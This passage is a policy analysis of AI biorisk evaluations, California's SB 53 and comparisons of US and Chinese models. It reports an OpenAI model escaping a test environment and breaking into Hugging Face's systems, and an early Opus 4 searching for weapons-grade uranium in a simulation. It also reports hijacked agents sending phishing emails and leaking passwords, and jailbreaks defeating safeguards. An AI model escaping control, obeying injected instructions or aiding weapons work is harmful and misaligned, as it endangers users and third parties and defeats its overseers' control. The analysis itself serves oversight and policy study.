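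OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. Nobody measured uplift, but the specialists expected it to be greatest for users who already had laboratory experience and judgement, such as graduate students. Beginners would still need practical skills, and some of the model's errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The specialists thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

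The following month OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification, again acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, praised OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT agent because the company had acted without waiting for such evidence.

### The logic of precaution

A simple inequality can describe the decision both companies faced under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *H* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worthwhile if *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. If *H* is a thousand times *C*, a probability above 0.1% is enough.

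Outsiders can therefore infer from a precautionary classification only that the company thinks *p* is above some low threshold, so *p* could be 2% or 90%. The threshold also depends on the measure. A filter that occasionally blocks a legitimate biologist imposes a small burden, so slight evidence can justify it. A law forbidding the release of such models would impose a much larger burden and would need a correspondingly higher *p*. Someone who cites the ASL-3 decision in favour of such a law is using evidence that Anthropic gathered for a much less restrictive measure.

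Anthropic asked governments for fairly little on the basis of this evidence. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, classed the danger as low-probability and high-impact and mentioned "healthy debate" among Anthropic's staff about its size. The paper supported measures that uncertain evidence can justify, namely the publication of safety frameworks and test results, government testing through CAISI, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

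The weakness of this approach is that the doubt behind a precautionary label can go unresolved. Once a model does too well on the simpler tests, they can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Confirming that the model has the ability typically takes a human uplift trial, which Anthropic described as much harder and more complex to run. By the time a trial is finished, the developer may have released a better model. Eventually every frontier model has the label, and it no longer helps to identify which models are actually dangerous.

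### How the doubt got lost

Semafor (2025) headlined its report on ChatGPT agent *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk*. According to the report, OpenAI had classed the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", though the headline omitted the qualifier "potentially". In the system card, the quoted words come from a sentence in which OpenAI first states that it has no definitive evidence that the model could do this. OpenAI was quoting the definition of its threshold, but Semafor presented that definition as the reason for the decision.

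The developers also contributed to this. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Perrigo (2025) reported in Time, citing Anthropic's chief scientist, that the newest models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons. "Might be capable" is compatible with "we cannot rule it out", but most people will hear the first as a statement about the model and the second as a statement about the tests. OpenAI's "High capability" label has a similar effect, because readers are likely to remember the label even though OpenAI goes on to explain that it has not established the capability.

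Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, made the precautionary case more carefully. In a public post that Fortune (2025) quoted, he wrote that OpenAI could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible.

### Better than virologists, on paper

The most widely quoted evidence that models had become dangerous came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC built it in 2025 with practising virologists. Its questions describe a laboratory procedure going wrong, often with a photograph, and are meant to have answers that people cannot look up. Chow (2025) reported in *New Lab Partner*, an article for Time, that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their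 own areas of expertise. Two models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 43.8% and 37.6%.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions had more than quadrupled over that time.

The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. Each question asks for a judgement on several statements, and in the version that developers usually report, a single wrong judgement means no credit for the question. If there are five statements and the judgements are independent, a virologist who gets each one right 74% of the time will score about 22%, and a model that gets each one right 85% of the time will score about 44%. The model's score is double the virologist's, although it is only 11 percentage points more accurate on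 each statement.

Anthropic considered the test saturated by the time of Opus 4, because its previous model had already beaten the experts. The questions also leave out openly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, describes the VCT as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

### At the bench

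Active Site, a non-profit, ran the laboratory trial with 153 novices from June to August 2025. The trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision because Opus 4 was one of the models participants used. They also had access to Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, OpenAI's o3 and, from August, GPT-5.

Although AI made no significant difference to how many people finished, there are signs that it helped modestly. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to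 2.62) and a 1.32-fold improvement in finishing the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

Those upper limits are below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic's ratio compares scores for written plans and this one compares success rates in a laboratory. Still, it suggests that the risk from novices doing laboratory work probably did not require ASL-3 for Opus 4. Anthropic could not have known that in May 2025, because the results came out nine months later.

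The trial's designers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. In Anthropic's own 2024 pilot, by contrast, all eight participants did so well on basic laboratory protocols that there was little room for Claude to help. A trial can detect uplift only if the tasks are too hard for most people alone but manageable with assistance, and such tasks are difficult to identify in advance.

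Models outscore virologists, yet novices who use them gain little, partly because experts write the test questions. A test question already contains the relevant details in the right vocabulary, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and then judge the reply. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and people who used the models more did no better in cell culture. Zhang and colleagues saw the same difficulty in work done entirely on a computer, where models alone often outscored the novices using them.

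The novices in that study were nevertheless 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with an expert baseline. But their accuracy was still low. A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts it at about 5% without AI and 17% with it.

Manual skill explains some of the rest. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text cannot. But the models' mistakes also mattered. In the cloning task that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined, 41% of people who used a workable approach succeeded, so the manual work was feasible for beginners. The mid-2025 models had also performed badly when prompts were poorly written.

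This matters for regulation because the two obstacles will not last equally long. Better language models may do little to make up for poor manual skills, but each new generation makes fewer mistakes in its advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues expected that a study with newer models could find more uplift. Cost need not prevent such a study. METR put the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions, and suggested that AI companies could pool the funding.

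### The policy rewrite of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new version, covers the company's models and safeguards together, whereas a system card focuses on one model. Anthropic expects to publish such a report every three to six months. The Center for AI Safety later criticised the company for its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

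The new reports give two estimates of each risk. The first is the marginal risk, which is how much Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The second is the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. This second estimate addresses the problem that arose over open models, where every release can look acceptable compared with the models already available.

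Anthropic kept ASL-3 in place for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and Sonnet 4 remained under ASL-2. It rated the overall risk that its models would help individuals or small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". This is consistent with its refusal to rule the ability out, because the rating takes the safeguards into account. Someone could fairly quote Anthropic as saying either that its models may help a novice build a weapon or that the risk of this is very low.

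Anthropic also concluded that the benefits to society of its continued AI development outweighed the harms. The company was assessing its own work, and no US federal law required it to submit that conclusion to anyone else.

### The blocked accounts of September 2026

In a 154-page report published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described misuse operations that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They ranged from cyberattacks to fraud, and almost all involved models less capable than its newest families, Fable and Mythos. In five case studies, researchers were doing advanced biological work that could also have supported biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Some users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their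 research, as McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further and reported that scientists had used the models to develop such weapons. This overstated the original wording, "could have supported", much as "raises the risk" had overstated "cannot rule out" a year earlier.

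The cases do show that people with scientific training sought help from Claude with hazardous biology, that some of them hid what they were doing, and that Anthropic's monitoring caught at least these five. Planners who assumed that nobody would seek such help need to reconsider.

Anthropic's examples are much weaker evidence of uplift. A request shows what the user wanted, but a trained biologist may have learned nothing new even from a full answer. As with other cases of real misuse, there is no comparison group. The ASL-3 threshold is about people with a basic technical education, and these users were researchers. Concealment is suspicious but does not prove an intention to make a weapon, since a scientist in a blocked country has another reason to hide a location. Anthropic described its examples as the most notable and novel it had found, and no one can count the attempts it missed,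 so the examples are of little use for estimating how common such attempts are.

Anthropic had blocked the users voluntarily, and the physician and journalist Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, saw gaps in the legal rules for AI safety, DNA screening and risky research. Her argument depends less on uplift than the headlines did. If only a private company sees a suspicious request and it may decide alone how to respond, there is a case for a duty to report, whether or not the model's answer was useful. A limit on models' biological knowledge would need evidence of uplift, which these cases lack.

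## California's law and the company reports behind it

In September 2025 California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they find. In *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum calls it "the first frontier AI law". The legislature justified the law partly by citing a report by outside experts, who had relied on the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Readers can therefore trace the developers' statements from the system cards to the statute and see which of their qualifications were kept.

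### The bill that failed

State senator Scott Wiener had proposed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, lists what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or about $10 million for a model that only just met the cost threshold.

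The ban on unsafe releases would have relied heavily on evaluations, but those available in 2024 could support few firm conclusions. The RAND and OpenAI trials published that January had found no significant help from chatbots, but were too small to rule it out. Each side could use that uncertainty in its argument. Wiener argued that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to set the rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

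*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Amodei's further caution that the "nascency" of the science of evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023 he had asked the US Senate for compulsory tests with a passing standard, and had treated the youth of the science as a reason to fund research. The two positions are compatible if a law can require a test without specifying it, but a law that sets a passing standard has to specify something about the test.

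Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He also objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead a group to produce the analysis.

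### What the experts cited

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill, but described current evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc" and advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk. It also wrote that evidence had grown that models add to the danger of novices obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and of people losing control of AI. Most of its evidence on weapons came from the developers.

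| Statement cited | How it appears | Were the qualifications kept? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025: "Medium" risk for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy | Paraphrase | No: the meaning of "Medium" is missing |
| Anthropic, February 2025: its next model may require ASL-3 safeguards | Quotation | Yes: "substantial probability" |
| OpenAI, April 2025: its models could soon help novices create known biological threats | Quotation | Yes: "on the cusp" |
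| Google, 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks | Quotation | Yes: reaching the critical level was "possible" |
| Anthropic, May 2025: Claude Opus 4 got stronger safeguards as a precaution | Paraphrase | Partly, in garbled form |
| Anthropic, May 2025: Opus 4 helped users source nuclear material | Paraphrase | No |
| OpenAI's o3 outperforms 94% of expert virologists | Paraphrase | No: the comparison covered only troubleshooting questions |

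Bommasani and colleagues preserved the qualifications wherever they quoted a company, but weakened or omitted them wherever they paraphrased one. They changed the nuclear example most, writing that Opus 4 had demonstrated CBRN-related capabilities that included helping users "source nuclear-grade uranium". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes an early version of the model, which testers had instructed to act as a shopping assistant for illegal goods and not to moralise. In a simulated environment, it searched extensively for weapons-grade nuclear material but found no direct listings. Anthropic reported this as excessive obedience to harmful instructions, and said that after further training the model would very rarely behave that way. The episode is good evidence that safeguards can fail during development, but hardly evidence that the released model could help anyone obtain uranium.

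Bommasani and colleagues use one negative too many in describing the Opus 4 precaution. They write that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which literally means that the safeguards might have been unnecessary. Anthropic meant that it could not rule out that the model did need them. Most readers will have understood this, but they would not have learned that Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

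OpenAI's "Medium" CBRN rating is weaker evidence of change than it looks, because OpenAI had already given its o1-preview model the same rating on 12 September 2024, more than two weeks before the veto. By February 2025, the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy had risen, but the CBRN rating had not. The rating is also little evidence of whether a model could help novices, because under the framework OpenAI was then using, Medium meant that a model could give existing experts meaningful help.

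That leaves two forecasts about weapons, an early warning about cyberattacks and a precaution. Anthropic made its February forecast and its May precaution under the same policy, so the two judgements are not independent. No developer reported in these statements that a model had definitely reached the dangerous level. Still, several competing companies were now warning that their models were near a danger threshold they had set themselves, which is a reason to want to know more. Bommasani and colleagues recommended ways to learn more: more disclosure, more testing by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

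Wiener rewrote his new bill to follow them within about a month, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. The final law cites the experts' report in the legislature's findings and refers cautiously to advances that "could pose potential catastrophic risk". The Assembly committee's analysis went further. It stated, without citing any test, that a frontier model "can" guide a user in making a previously unknown deadly pathogen. It also described the 2023 MIT classroom exercise without mentioning that it had no comparison group. Another of its examples was a drug-discovery system that researchers altered in 2022 to propose toxic chemicals, and that generated 40,000 candidates in six hours. SB 53 would not cover such a specialised system because it applies only to very large general-purpose models. Newsom had complained about the same gap in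 SB 1047.

### What SB 53 requires

The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies most duties only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures its models against theft and manages the risks of using them internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

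The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
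- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Information does not count if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This clause makes marginal risk part of the statute, with sources outside AI, such as textbooks and websites, as the fixed baseline. A developer therefore cannot argue that its model is harmless because a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers.

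Evaluations are central to the law, but it does not name a test, set a score or forbid the release of a model that does badly. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them. A system card meets the reporting requirement if it contains the required information. The Assembly committee noted that such documents vary widely in depth, which can create the false impression that some models are safer than others. A company that tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities will tend to have more alarming results to publish than one that tests little.

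SB 53 attaches new legal consequences to publishing these results. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The wording covers statements that exaggerate the risk as well as those that understate it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

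Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been injured or a catastrophic risk has come about. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No deaths or injuries were reported, so the category most likely to apply is the only one that does not require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is legally unclear whether escaping from a test environment counts as deceiving the developer, so a model can apparently break into another company's systems without clearly triggering a duty to tell the state.

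### Carrying out the law

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list choices that California still had to make about carrying out the law a year after it passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They want the state to build up its capacity for evaluation and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's Department of Technology is due to make annual recommendations on who should count as a frontier developer, starting in January 2027. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

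Singer and colleagues describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation disputes the point about verification. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it argues that there is no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection, since officials can receive documents and sue but have no power under the law to run their own tests on a model. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to meet opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology industry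 associations opposed it or asked for further changes.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also relies on company frameworks but gives a regulator more basis for judging them. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" can sign the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. By default, this category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the regulator may consider other evidence, such as capability evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. In California, the company decides how demanding its framework will be. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still run most of the tests in both places.

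### Evidence for the rule and proof of compliance

Developers designed the tests whose results helped to justify SB 53. Results from the same tests, published in the same system cards, now show that the developers are complying with the law.

This is less circular than it sounds, because justifying the law and complying with it require different things of a test. The burden of a disclosure law is small compared with the harm it might help prevent, so a modest probability of danger is enough to justify it, and the hedged statements of early 2025 were enough to establish that probability. Compliance requires only that the company publish honest results and keep its promises. Neither use depends on the tests being good enough to show that a model is safe. A developer can comply fully while using a lenient threshold and a weak test, so it is a mistake for a company, a customer or a court to treat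 compliance as if it showed safety.

The penalties also give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework and a precise commitment is easier to break. The frameworks were already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The review scored written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice, but the attorney general can enforce only the written commitments under SB 53. The law also lets companies weaken them. To drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 policy rewrite, a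 developer would only need to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Some scholars think this kind of arrangement serves the companies' interests. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that companies use evaluations as marketing, offer them as a method of governance and cite them as evidence for or against regulation. They argue that officials and companies discuss evaluations as if they were technical standards, which experts in a field draw up by consensus and a recognised body approves. Most evaluations have not gone through such a process. Treating them as standards gives AI companies authority over matters that would otherwise belong to legislators and to specialists in fields such as consumer protection or civil rights. SB 53 gives this argument some support, because part of the benchmark it sets for companies comes from the industry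 itself. One of its findings describes the frameworks as "an industry best practice", and companies must explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into them.

Yew and Judge go further and class evaluations among the tools companies can use to change the law in their favour. A company that describes the science as rigorous but immature can present itself as the technical authority and steer regulators towards voluntary commitments. Besides Amodei's remark on SB 1047, they cite OpenAI's 2023 advice to the US government to focus on maturing "nascent" evaluation practices. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that their protective purpose is necessarily insincere, but even a useful test can help prevent stricter rules.

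California's experience supports only part of this. Immature science did help to defeat a bill that could have blocked releases, and the law that replaced it asks companies to do in a more orderly way much of what the leading ones already did. But the evaluations did not stave off legislation altogether. They helped to bring it about, and they turned voluntary promises into enforceable ones. The larger danger is one that ARI raised: a modest state law might become the national standard. If Congress adopted SB 53's terms and barred the states from going beyond them, a law meant to gather evidence for later rules could end up preventing those rules. (OpenAI's own request for federal legislation in autumn 2026 went further than SB 53, since it included evaluations that a model must pass.)

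The best defence of the arrangement is that developers have the unreleased models, the versions without safeguards and many of the people who know how to test them. A legislature that refused to use company evidence in 2025 would have had little else, and getting better evidence would have depended on the companies providing access. Bommasani and colleagues noted that companies already produce much of the information that a disclosure law would cover, so publishing it takes comparatively little extra effort. They also took the critics' worry seriously, and cited tobacco companies, which hid their own research on smoking, to argue that disclosure needs independent verification. They considered developers alone "simply inadequate" at understanding the technology and its risks. They recommended legal protection for outside researchers, because some companies threaten in their terms of service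 to ban people who test their models without permission.

The legislature took up most of this advice but did not require third-party evaluations. Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency. The corresponding finding in SB 53 repeats their sentence almost word for word but omits third-party evaluations. A developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but it can lawfully report that none did.

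Independent expertise is also scarce because AI companies hire some of the experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped to write the Carnegie study, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers now works at OpenAI. Another of the study's writers went to California's Office of Emergency Services. Carnegie discloses all three moves and states that each person had finished the work before moving. Governments can evidently recruit such experts too, but a state that wants to check the companies' tests will have to compete with the companies for people who can do it.

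## DeepSeek: a rival's models called both inferior and dangerous

The system cards behind California's law described the developers' own models. Anthropic also tested models from a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, while arguing for stricter US export controls on the chips used to train AI. Export controls restrict what companies may sell abroad, and in 2026 the US government also applied them to an American AI model.

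DeepSeek released a model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason step by step, the following month. The models came close to the best US models on some tasks, and DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at about $6 million. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. Some people now thought the existing US export controls on AI chips were ineffective, and others thought they were counterproductive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less computing power, while US companies lost sales.

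### The case for chip controls

Amodei replied within days in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that V3 fit existing trends and was not a leap ahead. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 worse than the leading US models, by an amount he equated to a factor of two in training cost. Together, these estimates meant that a model costing an eighth as much as US models from a year earlier would be on trend. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, the expected cost would be just under $4 million, so DeepSeek's $6 million was not unusually low. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had roughly matched US models 7 to 10 months older, for much less money. Both factors were his own estimates, and he declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders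 can check his reasoning but not the result.

Amodei then argued that cheaper training made the controls more important, because companies spend the savings on training better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. US companies would have those chips. The United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead if China could not get them, but if it could, China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought the controls had never been meant to stop purchases of that size, and that smugglers would find it much harder to hide $100 billion worth of chips.

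This argument works only if DeepSeek is neither too good nor too bad. If it had beaten the best US models with a fraction of the chips, chips would look less important, and if it had been hopeless, nobody would have worried about it. The argument's weakness is that almost any result in between supports the controls, since a wide gap suggests that they work and a narrow one suggests that they need tightening. Anthropic's description of DeepSeek changed over time. In January Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained by resources than US companies, so the controls had not forced it to innovate. In September Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told Congress that DeepSeek had a fourfold disadvantage in computing, and offered this as evidence that the controls were holding it back. Both can be true, since Amodei had expected the gap in chips to grow, but the change shows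 how easily the argument can be adapted to new facts.

The essay did not mention bioweapons or safeguards. Amodei objected that DeepSeek was "beholden to an authoritarian government", but wrote that he did not see the company itself as an adversary.

### The bioweapons test

Amodei discussed the bioweapons test in February, when an interviewer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, asked whether he had a message for DeepSeek. He said its model had done worse than basically any other that Anthropic had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating information about bioweapons. He immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way", but said they might be later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the concern seriously.

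Amodei said Anthropic tested whether a model could generate information that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. But the result he gave was about the model's willingness to answer, and a model that answers every question can still get them all wrong. Anthropic published no questions, scores or error rates at the time, and Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model it had tested.

In September, Clark (2025) gave some numbers in *Questions for the Record*, which answered members of the House committee on competition with China. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to R1-0528, an updated R1 from May 2025. It refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. If the questions were independent, a difference as large as that between four and 12 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the DeepSeek model probably was more willing to answer. But the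 Claude models failed to refuse about half the questions, although the congresswoman who asked about the test had said that Claude "consistently" refused such requests.

Clark gave no figures for how accurate or useful the answers were, but he reported that the R1 models lacked abilities that would create "materially new national security risks". In the same answer, he urged Congress to keep DeepSeek from getting the computing infrastructure it needed to overtake US developers. Anthropic was now presenting the test alongside the case for chip controls, though it had found that the models' abilities did not yet make them dangerous.

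One public score suggests that DeepSeek was not far behind in biological knowledge. R1 scored 38.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against a human average of 22.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That is close to the scores of the leading US models of early 2025, although R1 handles only text and presumably took a version of the test without photographs. These scores measure knowledge, not how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

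### CAISI's evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI published a much broader comparison of three DeepSeek models and four US models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks. One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

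The differences in security were larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to be hijacked, meaning that they followed instructions an attacker had slipped into the material they were working on. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, said that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

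CAISI's 2026 results were less favorable to the United States. In May, CAISI (2026) judged that a new model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap was about two months. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it fixed its set of tests in advance and some of them were private. On its combined scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. This gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so if V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. But V4 Pro was now cheaper than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

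By July the strongest Chinese models came from other companies. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open model, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), matched the cyber abilities of a US model released four months earlier. CAISI called its safeguards and security "mixed". The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even under a jailbreak, and none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused to build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when CAISI did not say the purpose was malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did. As in Anthropic's test, the biology results measured willingness and detail, but not accuracy.

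Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a model from a third Chinese company, Moonshot AI. In an attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

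The gap then almost closed in one area, cyber capability. In September CAISI called Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open model so far. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests. In those tests, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. A difference that small does not show which model is better. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models.

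### Three claims and the rules they support

In his statement, Lutnick treats three claims as one: that Chinese models are less capable, that they have weaker safeguards, and that their developers are subject to a foreign government. In a joint report with the House committee on competition with China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) does the same. It cites the findings on GLM-5.3 and warns that the developers of AI used by American companies increasingly "answer to Beijing". Each claim needs its own evidence and supports a different kind of rule.

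A model being less capable is mostly a reason for customers not to buy it, but it matters for chip controls because it helps show how large a lead the controls protect. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei agreed with opponents of US safety laws that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He wanted a lead because he thought US developers who were two years ahead could spend perhaps six months making their systems safe. The eight-month lead that CAISI measured in May 2026 would leave only about two months after such a pause. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by only four to seven months, so a six-month pause might have used up the whole lead.

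Hijacking harms whoever runs the agent, and a company can avoid it by choosing another model. Compliance with malicious requests harms third parties, who can't avoid it that way. Chip controls do nothing about either problem in a model that is already available for download, though they may delay the next model. Rules that require testing, or that keep insecure models out of government systems, address these findings more directly. The Center for a New American Security asks the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to the Chinese version of its report published on Huxiu.

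The argument for chip controls depends mainly on the claim about government, which none of these tests can establish. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. This shows a bias in the models' answers, but not what the state could order the company to do. The worry about military power would remain even if DeepSeek had the best safeguards in the world, because a government that controls a developer can have the safeguards switched off. A poor refusal rate on biology questions therefore adds very little to Amodei's January argument.

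### Can a weaker model be more dangerous?

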